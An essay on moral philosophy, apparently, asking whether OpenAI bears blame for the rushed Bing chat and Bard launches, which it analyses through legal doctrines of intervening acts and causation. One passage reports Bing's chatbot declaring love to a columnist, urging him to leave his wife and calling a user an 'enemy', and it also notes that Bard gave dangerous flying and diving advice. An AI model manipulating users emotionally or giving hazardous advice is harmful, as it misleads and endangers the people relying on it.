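# Is OpenAI to blame for the Bing and Bard rush? The free choices of Microsoft and Google as intervening acts

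## ChatGPT, Bing chat and Bard, and the question of blame

Between November 2022 and March 2023, three companies opened AI chatbots to the public. OpenAI, a San Francisco start-up that Microsoft had backed since 2019, released ChatGPT. Microsoft followed with a chatbot inside its search engine, Bing, and Google with one called Bard. All three ran on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next. All three could produce falsehoods in fluent, confident prose. Microsoft and Google released their chatbots despite objections from some of their staff.

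Journalists often describe OpenAI as the company that started the rush. Quartz wrote in *ChatGPT changed the world* (2025) that OpenAI "accidentally started an arms race". But starting the rush doesn't necessarily make OpenAI to blame for it, especially since executives at Microsoft and Google, two of the world's largest companies, chose for themselves to carry it on. Moral philosophers have long argued over whether a later person's free choice relieves an earlier person of blame for what follows, a problem lawyers discuss under the name *novus actus interveniens*, Latin for "a new act intervening".

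### The launches

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, free of charge, as a "research preview". In its announcement, OpenAI (2022) said it wanted users' feedback and conceded that the chatbot "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". According to an account that Willison (2023) posted, some employees had a betting pool on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT reached a million users within five days.

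Google's managers declared a "code red" within weeks, as Grant and Metz reported in the New York Times that December, and the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, upended the work of numerous groups to respond. The story was circulating by 21 December, when Hemmadi's *Google faces chatbot challenge to search dominance* (2022) appeared. Google already had a chatbot, LaMDA, that could rival ChatGPT, but had commercial as well as ethical reasons to hold it back. Advertising brought in more than 80% of the company's revenue, and a person who gets a perfect answer from a chatbot has little reason to click on an ad.

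On Monday 6 February 2023, Pichai (2023) announced Bard in *An important next step on our AI journey*. Bard ran on a lightweight version of LaMDA and would go first to "trusted testers", then to the public "in the coming weeks". The next day, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and OpenAI's, Sam Altman, together unveiled the new Bing, which ran on an OpenAI model that Microsoft (2023) described as more powerful than ChatGPT. Bing opened that day as a limited preview with a waitlist. "I want people to know that we made them dance," Nadella said of Google, in an interview that Bove (2023) quoted in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he hopes Google is ready to compete*.

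Google held its own event in Paris on Wednesday 8 February. Shortly before it began, Reuters pointed out a mistake in Google's Twitter advertisement for Bard. Asked what to tell a nine-year-old about the James Webb Space Telescope, Bard had credited it with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, which a telescope in Chile had taken in 2004. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost $100 billion in market value that day. In *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*, Coulter and Bensinger attribute the fall to a lacklustre presentation as well as the wrong answer. According to CNBC reporting relayed in gHacks' *Google employees criticize Bard's botched announcement*, employees complained on an internal forum that the announcement was "rushed" and "botched".

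Microsoft's troubles began the following week. On 14 February Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, talked with Bing's chatbot for two hours, during which it produced declarations of love and urged him to leave his wife. Mollman (2023) reported in *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing* that the exchange left Roose "deeply unsettled". The chatbot called another user an "enemy", according to TweakTown's *Microsoft slaps limitations on Bing Chat after AI produces concerning answers*. By then people in more than 169 countries were trying the preview. Microsoft acknowledged in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* that conversations of 15 or more questions could lead to replies in a style it had not intended. On 17 February it limited users to five turns per conversation and 50 per day, a turn being one question and one reply, as it explained in *The new Bing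 & Edge – Updates to Chat*. Four days later it began loosening the caps, at first to six turns per conversation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back*.

Google opened Bard to sign-ups in the United States and Britain on 21 March, 111 days after ChatGPT's release and six weeks after Bing chat's. Hsiao and Collins (2023), in *Try Bard and share your feedback*, called Bard an early experiment and warned that such models can give false information "while presenting it confidently". By then Google was responding to both OpenAI and Microsoft. Liedtke (2023), in *Google just opened up a waitlist for its 'Bard' chatbot*, described Bard as a product to counter Microsoft's early lead, in a sentence that did not mention OpenAI.

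### What could be wrong with a rush

In the sense that matters for blame, Microsoft and Google rushed if they launched their chatbots earlier, or with less checking, than they otherwise would have. Three launches in four months is fast, but the pace alone does not show that either happened. A company can launch early without checking less, by putting more people on the review, or it can keep to its planned date and skip half the review. An earlier launch brings the product's dangers forward and gives users, schools and lawmakers less time to prepare for them. Launching with less checking is the more serious charge because it adds dangers that a proper review would have caught.

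Some of the evidence for less checking is fairly direct. Google proposed a "green lane" to shorten its process for assessing and reducing harms, according to a New York Times report that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) cited in January. *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a Communications Today reprint of New York Times reporting from April 2023, drew on internal documents and fifteen current and former employees of the two companies. It traced a new willingness to take risks with ethical guidelines to ChatGPT's success. Other evidence is more ambiguous. Grant and Metz reported that Google had reassigned people from its Trust and Safety department to help develop and release AI products. That might have left fewer people to check the products or brought safety staff closer to them. The companies replied that they had limited the first releases and built filters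 against hate speech and obviously harmful content. It is also harder to say what Microsoft would "otherwise" have done, because it had begun work on its chatbot before ChatGPT came out.

Microsoft also argued that some faults only come to light in public use. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab". This is hard to accept in full. Before the launch, an employee could have kept a conversation going for two hours, and a cap on turns required no new research. Google capped the length of Bard's conversations from the start, though by then it had Bing's example to learn from.

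The most obvious harm from a chatbot released in a hurry is a false answer that somebody acts on. Shortly before Bard's launch, Google asked employees to try it, and Insurance Journal's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) reports some of the results. One employee found that Bard regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would end in a crash. Another got answers about scuba diving that would probably cause serious injury or death. Staff at the two companies also worried about users becoming emotionally attached to a chatbot, mass harassment, and disinformation flooding Facebook groups. These are mostly risks rather than injuries, and the advice on landing a plane came from an internal test. The only loss given a figure, the $100 billion, fell on Alphabet's own shareholders. Blame for the rush is therefore largely blame for exposing people to danger,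 which is a real moral fault but a different one from hurting them.

Another harm is the weakening of safety habits across the industry. It is the hardest to measure and may be the most serious, because a company that has shortened a review once will find it easier to do so again. The pressure also reached Meta, where employees circulated memos urging faster approval of AI products, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. In December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" of his own because Google's Gemini was gaining ground, and promised a new model the following week, as Fortune (2025) reported. This is good evidence that the pressure to respond to rivals lasted and that OpenAI came to feel it too, but it is not evidence that OpenAI checked the new model less carefully.

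### Causes, choices and blame

Suppose Ana and Ben run neighbouring market stalls. Ana starts selling wild-mushroom soup, and by noon she has a long queue. Ben has been planning to sell his own next month, after someone who knows mushrooms has checked the ones he picked. He sees his customers leaving, and the next morning he sells his soup unchecked, and several people who eat it fall ill.

Ana is the initiator, the one whose earlier act somebody else responded to. Ben is the later decider, who acts after her and brings about the illness more directly. Ana's soup is a but-for cause of the illness because without it, the illness would not have happened, or not when and as it did. This test is very easy to pass. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, Henry VIII's obesity was probably necessary for England's defeat of the Spanish Armada, but nobody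 would call it a cause of the defeat. Anglo-American courts therefore also ask whether the link between the act and the harm is close enough to hold the person responsible for the harm.

The causal connection may not be close enough if there was an intervening act, a later person's act between the first act and the harm that may relieve the first person of responsibility. Ben's decision to sell may be such an act. The best-known account of when an intervening act has this effect is H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré's *Causation in the Law* (1959). As Summers (2018) explains in *Commonsense causation in the law*, they held that a "free deliberate and informed" act by someone who means to exploit the situation breaks the causal connection with what went before. Ben's decision looks like a voluntary choice of this kind, because nobody threatened him, he had a night to think it over, and he knew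 that no one had checked the mushrooms. If Ana had falsely assured him that an expert had approved them, his choice would not have been informed and she would be much more open to blame.

Lawyers disagree about when a later person's act relieves the first person of responsibility. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's list of conditions, the later person must usually have intended the harm or been reckless about it, and carelessness is not enough. He must also have acted independently of any motive the first person supplied. Ben did not mean to poison anyone, and his motive came from the sight of Ana's queue, so Ana might not escape responsibility as easily under these stricter conditions.

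Foreseeability concerns whether a reasonable person in Ana's place would have expected this kind of response from Ben. Hart and Honoré treated it separately from choice because, on their account, a free act can count as the cause of a harm even when everyone could foresee it. Anyone who thinks foreseeability should settle the matter will judge Ana more harshly than Hart and Honoré would, and much of the disagreement about OpenAI starts from this difference.

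Blame, which is moral fault for a result, also differs from liability, which is a legal duty to pay or be punished for it. Ben's customers might be able to claim compensation from him but not from Ana, even if she behaved badly, say by taunting him into competing. Conversely, where the law imposes strict liability, a seller may have to pay for harm he took every care to avoid.

### What a legal doctrine can add to a moral question

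Even if blame and liability differ, lawyers are worth consulting about blame, partly because judges have had to decide such cases with people's money and freedom at stake, and without a philosophical theory to defend. Hart and Honoré also claimed that the courts' distinctions rest on those that people draw in everyday life, a claim that Lipton (1992) examines in *Causation Outside the Law*. If they were right, the case law is a long record of ordinary thinking about responsibility, which opposing lawyers have had strong incentives to test. Hart and Honoré's method was weak, because they relied on their own sense of how people talk, and the legal scholar Jane Stapleton has called judges' appeals to common sense "an empty slogan". Summers answers that later psychological experiments support their principle about choice, though it needs refining.

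People do reason in this way, but that does not show that they are right to. Summers reads Hart and Honoré as explaining what judges do without justifying it, and Hart and Honoré themselves allowed that we might not want such notions to dominate our judgements of responsibility. Courts also have concerns that a moral critic can set aside. Some theorists think the point of liability is to give people incentives for the future, which could be a reason to place it on someone who did little wrong. A criminal court must be sure beyond reasonable doubt of what would have happened otherwise, whereas a moral judgement can rest on what is likely and can come in degrees. The doctrine also developed in cases about stabbings, fires and delayed trains, so applying it to product launches by rival companies means arguing by analogy. Even a ruling on a developer's liability for its rivals' launches would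 not settle whether the developer was morally at fault.

There are three main positions on whether OpenAI is to blame for the rush that followed ChatGPT's launch, which is a separate question from whether another firm would have launched a popular chatbot anyway. The first is that the free choices of Microsoft and Google were intervening acts that relieve OpenAI of blame. The second is that ChatGPT's release was a provocation, meaning that it gave rivals a strong reason to respond without asking or forcing them to, and that OpenAI remains to blame because it could have foreseen their response. The third is that blame is not a fixed sum, so OpenAI, Microsoft and Google can each be fully to blame for the same result.

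## The case that the rivals' free choices cut off OpenAI's blame

According to the view that free choices relieve an initiator of blame, the people who ordered the rush are at fault for it. OpenAI put a chatbot on its own website. Executives at Google and Microsoft considered their own products, heard objections from their staff, and launched. Someone who takes this view can accept that ChatGPT was a but-for cause of those launches, and even that OpenAI should have seen them coming. OpenAI would still be to blame for any harm ChatGPT caused, but not for Bing chat or Bard.

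### Hart and Honoré's rule

The view rests on a sentence in the second edition of *Causation in the Law* (1985). Hart and Honoré wrote that a second person's act normally relieves the first of criminal responsibility if the act is "free, deliberate, and informed", if the second person "intends to exploit the situation created by the first", and if the two are not acting in concert. People act in concert when they pursue a shared plan or one knowingly gives substantial help to the other. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, approved the sentence in 1996 and again in 2007, as the Court of Appeal noted in *Benjamin Luke Field v R* (2026).

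An act is free, in this sense, if nobody forced the person to do it. Hart and Honoré held that someone who uses threats, lies or authority to bring about a crime can reasonably be said to cause the other person's act. In a passage that the English lawyer Glanville Williams quoted in *Finis for Novus Actus?* (1989), they said that someone who takes a bribe or follows advice merely acts "in consequence of" it. An act is deliberate if the person had a chance to weigh it, and did not just flinch or panic. It is informed if he knew what he was doing and in what circumstances, even if he did not know how it would turn out.

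The condition about exploiting the situation excludes some free acts. If a house-sitter leaves a door open, a thief who walks in exploits the situation, but a neighbour who goes in to shut the door and knocks over a vase does not, even though she acts just as freely. The word "normally" leaves room for exceptions, since Hart and Honoré were describing how judges usually decide.

### Influencing people and causing things

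Williams gave the rule a general justification, which he called the "autonomy doctrine". It places responsibility on the last person to make a free and informed choice, together with any accomplices. I may urge you to do something, he wrote, or tell you that it will pay, but I do not cause your act in the way that putting a kettle on the stove makes the water boil. He rejected as extreme the view that each of us has a duty not to lead other people into doing harm. Under that duty, a company would have to ask before every launch what its least careful competitor might do in reply.

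Williams did not deny that psychologists can study the causes of behaviour. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), a critique of his article, points out that he offered the doctrine as a principle about whom to hold responsible and expressly not as a scientific theory. Canadian judges recently drew a similar line in negligence law. Plaxton (2026) reports in *The dustbin of history?* that the Supreme Court of Canada unanimously dropped the term "legal causation" as confusing. Three of the judges wrote that only factual causation is strictly a causal question, and that whether the connection is close enough for liability is a normative one. An industry analyst can therefore say that ChatGPT caused Bard without contradicting a moral critic who holds Google alone responsible. But the autonomy doctrine then needs a moral argument, because no fact about what led to what could establish it.

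The American legal scholar Sanford Kadish supplied one in *Complicity, Cause and Blame* (1985). Water boiling on a stove had to boil, given the heat and the pressure, but when we blame someone for a choice, we assume he could have decided otherwise, however strong his reasons were. Kadish concluded that we influence other people's choices but do not cause them. He thought this explained why criminal law has a separate doctrine of complicity. If a man who urges a murder had caused the killing, he would be a murderer, and lawyers would not need the idea of an accomplice. Williams found this argument unanswerable, but *Novus Actus and Beyond* replies that an accomplice's help may well be a cause of the crime, and that lawyers may have separate rules for accomplices because they want to specify and limit what accomplices answer for.

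In *Are There Any Absolute Rights?* (1981), the philosopher Alan Gewirth reached a similar principle without relying on the courts. In his main example, terrorists threaten to destroy a distant city with nuclear weapons unless a man named Abrams tortures his mother to death. Abrams refuses, and the terrorists carry out the threat. Gewirth argued that Abrams is not responsible for the deaths because of the "principle of the intervening action", which holds that a person's moral responsibility for a harm ends if somebody else, who knows the relevant circumstances, intervenes and causes the harm intentionally or recklessly. Gewirth also applied the principle to Martin Luther King Jr., whose critics held him responsible for the riots and deaths that followed civil rights demonstrations. Gewirth replied that the responsibility lay with King's opponents.

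Gewirth's version fits the chatbot launches better than Hart and Honoré's in one respect, because it covers recklessness, and nobody suggests that Google or Microsoft wanted to hurt their users. The example of King also shows why the view is attractive. If other people's bad reactions counted against us, the most hostile or careless among them would decide what the rest of us may do. But Abrams had an overwhelming reason to refuse and King had an excellent reason to march, which surely explains some of our reluctance to blame them. OpenAI was free to release a chatbot, but it had no comparable reason to do so that November.

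Kadish's distinction also gives us reason to object when people say that ChatGPT forced Google's hand. That description treats Google's executives as a mechanism that produces a chatbot when triggered. It is a little insulting to them, and it also excuses them, because we don't blame mechanisms for what they do. Anyone who wants to criticise Sundar Pichai or Satya Nadella for launching too soon has to treat the decision as theirs.

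This is a good argument against the claim that OpenAI made its rivals launch. It is weaker against the claim that OpenAI gave them a strong reason to launch carelessly, since people, unlike objects, respond to reasons. Even if Google was fully responsible for Bard, OpenAI could also be responsible unless we accept the fixed-sum view, which assumes that blame for a result is one quantity, so that more for one person means less for another. *Novus Actus and Beyond* traces the legal rule to a similar assumption, that an act belongs to the person whose will controlled it and so cannot also belong to anyone else.

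### *Kennedy*, *Field* and *Root*

The leading English case is *R v Kennedy (No 2)*, which the House of Lords decided in 2007. *Causing trouble* (2007), a post on a New Zealand criminal law blog, sets out the facts. In September 1996, Marco Bosque told Kennedy that he wanted something to make him sleep. Kennedy prepared a dose of heroin and handed him the syringe. Bosque injected himself and soon stopped breathing. The Lords ruled that Kennedy was not guilty of manslaughter, because Bosque "had a choice whether to inject himself or not" and knew what he was doing. They said a supplier is "never" guilty of manslaughter in such a case if the user is a fully informed and responsible adult. They also overruled an earlier decision against a man who had held a belt tight around a drug user's arm while the user injected himself.

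In December 2026 the UK Supreme Court confirmed the rule in a murder case. Benjamin Field had pretended to love Peter Farquhar, a retired teacher, secretly drugged him and persuaded him to change his will. Farquhar died after drinking whisky and taking a prescribed sedative. The prosecution alleged that Field gave him the whisky intending to kill him. Field admitted the deception but denied murder, and a jury convicted him in 2019. Scottish Legal News' *Supreme Court dismisses Crown appeal over causation in Benjamin Field murder case* reports that the Supreme Court agreed unanimously that the trial judge had misdirected the jury. The justices held that a person's decision to drink is not uninformed merely because the supplier secretly hopes the drink will kill that person. Field now faces a retrial.

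On this reasoning, OpenAI's motives don't affect whether its rivals' choices relieve it of blame. Even if OpenAI had secretly hoped to start a race, Google would still have known what it was launching. But *Field* counts against this rule as a guide to blame. If the prosecution's account is true, most people would think Field to blame for Farquhar's death, whoever poured the last glass. A defender of the rule could answer that we are really blaming him for his plan, which was wicked whether or not it worked. That reading of our reaction is possible, but it doesn't seem to me the natural one.

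The Pennsylvania case *Commonwealth v. Root* comes closer to commercial rivalry because it involved a race. Root accepted another driver's challenge to race at night on a rural highway, and the two reached speeds of 70 to 90 miles an hour where the limit was 50. Near a bridge, in a no-passing zone, the challenger tried to overtake, swerved across the white line and hit a truck head-on. He died, and a jury found Root guilty of involuntary manslaughter. The state's chief justice, Jones (1961), accepted that Root had driven recklessly but threw out the conviction because the challenger's fatal swerve "was not forced upon him by any act of the defendant".

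Jones also insisted that criminal guilt requires a more direct cause than civil damages do. He recalled a truck driver whose double-parking led to a passing car hitting a girl as she walked around the truck. The truck driver's employer had to pay damages, but Jones thought it would have been "unthinkable" to convict the truck driver of manslaughter if the girl had died. Williams thought moral blame was closer to the criminal standard, because criminal law is "much more concerned with moral aspects", whereas civil courts are preoccupied with compensating victims. He had a point, and it is a reason to take *Kennedy* and *Root* seriously as reasoning about blame, even though moral blame might seem closer to the looser civil standard because nobody goes to prison for it.

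Justice Eagen dissented from Jones's opinion, calling the dead man's manoeuvre "a natural reaction to the stimulus of the situation", a situation that Root had helped to create. In *State v. McFadden* (1982), Iowa's Supreme Court also declined to follow *Root*. A drag racer's rival had lost control and swerved into oncoming traffic, killing himself and a six-year-old girl in another car. The court upheld the surviving racer's manslaughter convictions, relying on recklessness and foreseeability to limit liability instead of Jones's stricter test of causation. A Florida appeal court came closer to *Root* in *Velazquez v. State* (1990), where the only person to die was a racer who had, in the court's view, effectively killed himself.

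The girl in *McFadden* matters for the chatbot launches because, like her, the people who might have followed Bard's advice on scuba diving had not entered any race. Bosque and Root's challenger were the victims of their own choices, and it is easy to say that an adult may risk his own life. The rule does reach beyond self-harm. In *R v Latif*, the 1996 case in which the House of Lords first approved Hart and Honoré's sentence, a customs officer had carried a smuggler's drugs into Britain, and the Lords treated that as the officer's own free act. But the officer's choice hurt nobody, and the cases that protect the initiator most firmly are still those in which the person who made the later choice harmed himself.

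### Pressure, deception and acting in concert

Supporters of the rule accept that an initiator sometimes stays to blame. Williams made an exception for a later decider who acts under "intimidation or other pressure or stress resulting from the defendant's conduct". The 1773 English case *Scott v. Shepherd* illustrates such pressure. Shepherd threw a lighted firework into a crowded market, and two people in turn picked it up and threw it away from themselves before it exploded in Scott's face. The court held Shepherd liable. Jones made a similar distinction in *Root* when he discussed an earlier race in which a driver had cut sharply in front of his rival and forced him into a tree, leaving him no decision to make. Whether any commercial pressures come close to this is a separate question about how free Microsoft and Google were.

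The exception for deception covers lies that change what the later decider thinks he is doing. In an example used throughout the *Field* litigation, a friend falsely promises to rescue a weak swimmer if he gets into trouble, and the swimmer enters the water only because he believes the promise. The Court of Appeal found no evidence that Farquhar had drunk the whisky for any such reason. OpenAI warned at the launch that ChatGPT gave wrong answers. If it had instead announced that it had stopped chatbots from making things up, and Google had relied on that and skipped its own tests, Google would have been in the swimmer's position.

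Acting in concert is an exception for a different reason. Someone who joins in a wrongful plan may be to blame as an accomplice even if he did not cause what his partner did. The blog post on *Kennedy* notes that Kennedy avoided liability as an accomplice only because Bosque's injection was not itself a crime, so there was no offence for Kennedy to be a party to. Moral blame is not limited in this way, since we can think it wrong to help someone do something the law permits.

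### Google's choice

Google had its own researchers and reviewers, so it knew the risks without OpenAI having to explain them. It had already held back its own chatbot, partly on ethical grounds. In March 2023, according to New York Times reporting reprinted by Communications Today, two employees who reviewed AI products tried to stop the launch because they believed the chatbot made inaccurate and dangerous statements. Other employees had seen the chatbot's advice on landing a plane, and Google itself warned users about false answers.

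A company's choice to launch should count as informed if the company knew it had skipped a check, even if it didn't know what the check would have found. Ben, the soup seller, knew that nobody had checked his mushrooms, though he didn't know they were poisonous. Part of the charge against Google is that it checked less, and a company that checks less knows less about its product. It would be odd if the sloppiest launches therefore counted as the least informed and left the most blame with OpenAI.

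Google's decision was also deliberate. It announced Bard 68 days after ChatGPT's release and waited another six weeks before letting the public in, so it had time to think, unlike a driver who swerves on a dark road. OpenAI did not threaten Google and had no authority over it. Google could have kept Bard with its testers for another six months. It might have lost users and some of its share price, but a choice made under that kind of pressure can still be free, at least on Hart and Honoré's account.

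It is less clear that Google meant to exploit the situation. ChatGPT had shown that the public wanted chatbots, and Google wanted to meet that demand, but it was also defending its search business against a threat, which makes it look less like the thief at the open door. Gewirth's principle avoids this problem, but only if Google was reckless, meaning it knowingly took an unreasonable risk. The reviewers' objections support that charge, while the limited first release and the cap on conversation length count against it. So the view protects OpenAI better against blame for dangers that Google knew about and accepted than for dangers it overlooked.

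By March 2023 Google was responding to Microsoft's choice as well as to OpenAI's. On the view that a free choice cuts off earlier blame, two such choices, Nadella's and then Pichai's, came between ChatGPT and the public opening of Bard.

### Microsoft's choice

On knowledge, deliberation and freedom, Microsoft fits the rule even better than Google. According to the same New York Times reporting, Microsoft's ethicists and other employees warned in documents about the technology behind a planned chatbot. They did so about ten months before Google's reviewers objected to Bard, and so well before ChatGPT came out. Microsoft had no dominant search engine to protect and could have left Bing as it was. It also meant to exploit the situation, and Nadella came close to saying so when he talked about making Google dance. If ChatGPT only changed the timing of a product that Microsoft already wanted,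 it is hard to see Nadella's decision as a mere effect of OpenAI's release.

The case is harder to make if OpenAI and Microsoft acted together. OpenAI supplied the model inside Bing chat, and Sam Altman stood beside Nadella at the unveiling. *Kennedy* gives OpenAI some support, because the man who filled the syringe helped Bosque more than ChatGPT's release helped anyone, and the Lords still held that Bosque's act was his own. But Williams always made an exception for accomplices, so if OpenAI knowingly helped Microsoft to launch too early, Microsoft's free choice would not clear it. OpenAI would then be to blame for helping with Bing rather than for releasing ChatGPT, which is a different charge from having started a rush.

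### Doctors and police officers

The rule is hardest to reconcile with cases in which a professional's deliberate act did not relieve the original wrongdoer of responsibility. In *R v Pagett* (1983), a gunman held a teenage girl in front of him and fired at police officers. They fired back and killed her, and the gunman was found guilty of manslaughter. *Novus Actus and Beyond* observes that an officer's shot in such a case can be voluntary and careless enough for a civil court to award damages, so it is hard to call the shot unfree or uninformed. Even Jones, in *Root*, wrote that the gunman and the officer would each be a direct cause of the hostage's death.

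Cases involving doctors raise the same problem. In one old case, a doctor tried to revive the victim of an attack with brandy, which entered the victim's lungs and killed him, yet the attacker was still guilty of murder. In *R v Wallace* (2018), a woman had poured acid over her former partner while he slept. After months in a coma and with no hope of recovery, he moved to Belgium and asked for euthanasia, and doctors there assessed his request and gave him a lethal injection. It is hard to imagine a more deliberate or better-informed act. The trial judge ruled that there was no case of murder to answer, but the Court of Appeal disagreed and left the question to a jury, which did not convict her of murder.

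Defenders of the rule have two good replies. One is that the gunman and the attacker left the officer and the doctor no decent alternative, because somebody had to stop the gunman and somebody had to treat the patient. Google had no duty to release a chatbot, and nobody would have died if it hadn't. The other comes from Hart and Honoré's own sentence, since a doctor who treats a wound is trying to undo the situation, not exploit it. Neither Google nor Microsoft launched a chatbot to protect the public from ChatGPT.

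These replies still count the two companies' choices as free, but they make the rule less simple. The legal scholar Carl-Friedrich Stuckenberg, quoted in *Novus Actus and Beyond*, warns against stretching the word "voluntary" until every rescue counts as involuntary. A police officer under fire still decides whether to shoot. If the gunman is to blame anyway, it is because of what he did to the officer's options, so freedom, deliberation and knowledge aren't enough to settle who is to blame. Partly for this reason, the philosopher Joel Feinberg proposed asking how strong a stimulus the initiator supplied and how predictable the response was.

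## The case that a foreseeable provocation leaves OpenAI to blame

Feinberg made this proposal in "Causing Voluntary Actions", a 1966 essay on Hart and Honoré's book. He saw nothing mysterious in one person causing another's voluntary act. If he was right, OpenAI may be to blame for the launch of Bard even if Google's executives chose freely to launch it. ChatGPT's release would be a provocation, and OpenAI would be to blame for the rush if a reasonable company in its place would have expected rivals to respond that way.

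### Light and heavy triggers

Feinberg observed that one person often "triggers the action of another", knowingly or not. In passages that *Novus Actus and Beyond* quotes, he distinguished cases by how strong a stimulus it takes to make the other person act. If a slight, commonplace stimulus is enough, most of the explanation for what that person does lies in his own character, and we are readier to treat the act as his alone. The article adds the converse. If a very strong stimulus gets someone to do what he would otherwise almost certainly have resisted, he still decides to do it, but the act belongs partly to the person who supplied the stimulus.

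Suppose Ben, the soup seller, has sold unchecked mushrooms twice before and was only waiting for a sunny day to do it again. Ana's queue then explains very little about why his customers fell ill. Suppose instead that he has refused to sell unchecked mushrooms for twenty years, and gives in only when Ana has taken all his customers. He is still to blame, but it would be odd to explain the poisoning without mentioning her.

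*Novus Actus and Beyond* uses this idea to explain *Wallace*, the acid attack that ended in euthanasia. The victim wanted to live as long as he could hope to get better, and was willing to go through further painful treatment if it might let him move about again. He asked to die only when doctors ruled out any improvement. His decision was fully deliberate and informed, but he would not have made it if his attacker had not ruined his life. That seems a better explanation of the case than saying his choice was unfree.

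The idea works less well for *R v Blaue* (1975). A man stabbed a woman who, as a Jehovah's Witness, refused the blood transfusion that would have saved her, and the Court of Appeal upheld his manslaughter conviction. The article concedes that Feinberg's approach casts doubt on the decision, since her refusal came from her own beliefs and most patients would have accepted the blood. Most of us would still blame the man who stabbed her. How hard it was to trigger a response is evidence about who is responsible, but it can't settle the matter alone.

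The idea applies differently to Google's chatbot launch than to Microsoft's. Google had held back its own chatbot, although its internal work on generative AI had matched or exceeded OpenAI's before ChatGPT came out, according to Axios' *How ChatGPT rewired the tech world* (2023). Google then went into "code red", and six current and former Google and Meta employees described the pressure to move faster to The Philadelphia Inquirer. If providing a strong stimulus makes the initiator partly responsible for the act that follows, OpenAI is partly responsible for Bard.

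Microsoft was already working on a chatbot, so it needed much less provocation than Google. ChatGPT may have brought the launch forward, but what Microsoft wanted before November 2022 mostly explains Bing chat. So far as blame rests on provocation, OpenAI is more to blame for what Google, its competitor, did than for what Microsoft, its partner, did.

OpenAI put a free demonstration online, but Google was alarmed by how many people tried it, so the users helped supply the stimulus too. Feinberg could reply that trying a free chatbot is an easily triggered act, so the users' choices don't separate OpenAI from the alarm. That reply is fair if OpenAI had reason to expect so many users. If it didn't, the strength of the stimulus was partly an accident, and it is harder to blame OpenAI for it.

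### Expectable responses

Feinberg's other principle is that the more "expectable" a piece of human behaviour is, "whether voluntary or not", the less likely it is to break the causal connection with what went before. He didn't define "expectable", but *Novus Actus and Beyond* takes it to cover anything we know from experience to be the sort of thing people do, as well as odder reactions that the first actor had special reason to expect. In one of Feinberg's examples, a suicidal Mr Blue knows that Mr Firmview is determined to shoot anyone who says a certain phrase. Blue says it, counting on this bizarre reaction, and Firmview shoots him.

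Both of Feinberg's ideas are matters of degree, and they can conflict. A man with a famously short temper is easy to provoke, which suggests that he is responsible for his outbursts. But his outbursts are also easy to predict, which suggests that anyone who provokes him is responsible too. The article argues that an initiator who consciously exploits someone's weakness can't use how easy it was as an excuse. But it is hesitant to extend this to results that the initiator merely knew would follow. If a woman leaves her boyfriend, knowing that he will carry out his threat to kill himself, it seems wrong to say that his death is her doing.

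The same question arises if OpenAI knew that its partner Microsoft was eager to launch and that a popular chatbot would prompt it to do so. On the article's approach, that knowledge would count heavily against OpenAI if it wanted Microsoft to hurry, and less if it only expected Microsoft to hurry and released the chatbot for other reasons. If OpenAI had wanted to start a race, it would probably have done more to publicize the launch.

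In the article's account, foreseeability matters because a result nobody could have predicted gives a person no reason to act differently, so it would be unfair to blame him for it. Intention matters because someone trying to bring the result about already has every reason to stop. In one old case, a mother who wanted her baby dead gave a nurse a bottle of poison and called it medicine. The nurse never used it, but another child in the house fed it to the baby, and a court convicted the mother of murder. The article limits this reasoning to aims that are themselves criminal. A moral version would need a similar limit to distinguish trying to make a competitor abandon its safety checks from trying to make it hurry, which is ordinary business.

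If expectability were a test of blame, Martin Luther King Jr. would be to blame for the violence against civil rights marchers, since it was entirely expectable. Gewirth was right to resist that conclusion. Feinberg's principle is more plausible as a test only of whether an earlier act remains a cause. A critic of King would still have to show that he was wrong to march, given the risk, and a critic of OpenAI has to show something similar about releasing ChatGPT.

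### The American rules on intervening acts

American law on compensation for injuries has largely taken this route. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of the law called Restatements, which courts often follow but don't have to. Its Restatement (Second) of Torts (1965) covers intervening acts in sections 442 to 449. Section 442 lists factors to consider, including whether the later act caused a different kind of harm, whether it looks extraordinary in hindsight, whether it grew out of the situation the first person created, and how blameworthy the person who committed it was.

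The next sections are more definite. Under section 443, a normal response to the situation doesn't relieve the first person of liability. Under section 447, a careless response doesn't either, if the first person should have realised that someone might act that way or if a reasonable onlooker wouldn't find it highly extraordinary. Under section 448, a later person's crime or deliberate wrong usually does relieve the first person, unless he should have seen that he was creating the opportunity for it. Section 449 removes much of this protection. If the chance that somebody would act in a certain way is what made the first person's conduct careless, he is liable when somebody does, even if the act is criminal.

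The Restatement (Third), whose volume on physical harm appeared in 2010, is simpler. Under section 19, an act can be careless because it foreseeably invites or enables misconduct by others. Section 29 limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the act wrongful. This is the scope-of-risk rule, and section 34 applies it when someone else's independent act was also a cause. Once the act is clearly a but-for cause of the harm, the rule has three steps.

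1. Identify what was wrong with the first person's act. If nothing was, he isn't liable for carelessness, however predictable the response.
2. List the dangers that made it wrong, meaning the harms that a careful person would have counted at the time as reasons against it.
3. Decide whether the harm that happened came from one of those dangers. If it did, a later person's free choice is no defence.

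The Restatement (Third) illustrates the last step with a hunter who hands a loaded shotgun to a child. She drops it on her foot and breaks a toe. Handing her the gun was careless because it might go off, so he isn't liable for the toe, even though she would not have been hurt if he had kept it.

OpenAI's critics have trouble at the first step. Their most obvious complaint about ChatGPT is that OpenAI released it knowing it could give false answers. If releasing it was wrong for that reason, it was because ChatGPT's users might believe those answers. Someone who took Bard's advice on scuba diving would suffer the same sort of harm, but from another company's product. A critic could describe the danger more broadly, as the public coming to rely on untrustworthy chatbots, and that would include Bard's errors. But the rule doesn't settle how broadly to describe a danger, and choosing a description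 because it gives the desired answer doesn't support that answer.

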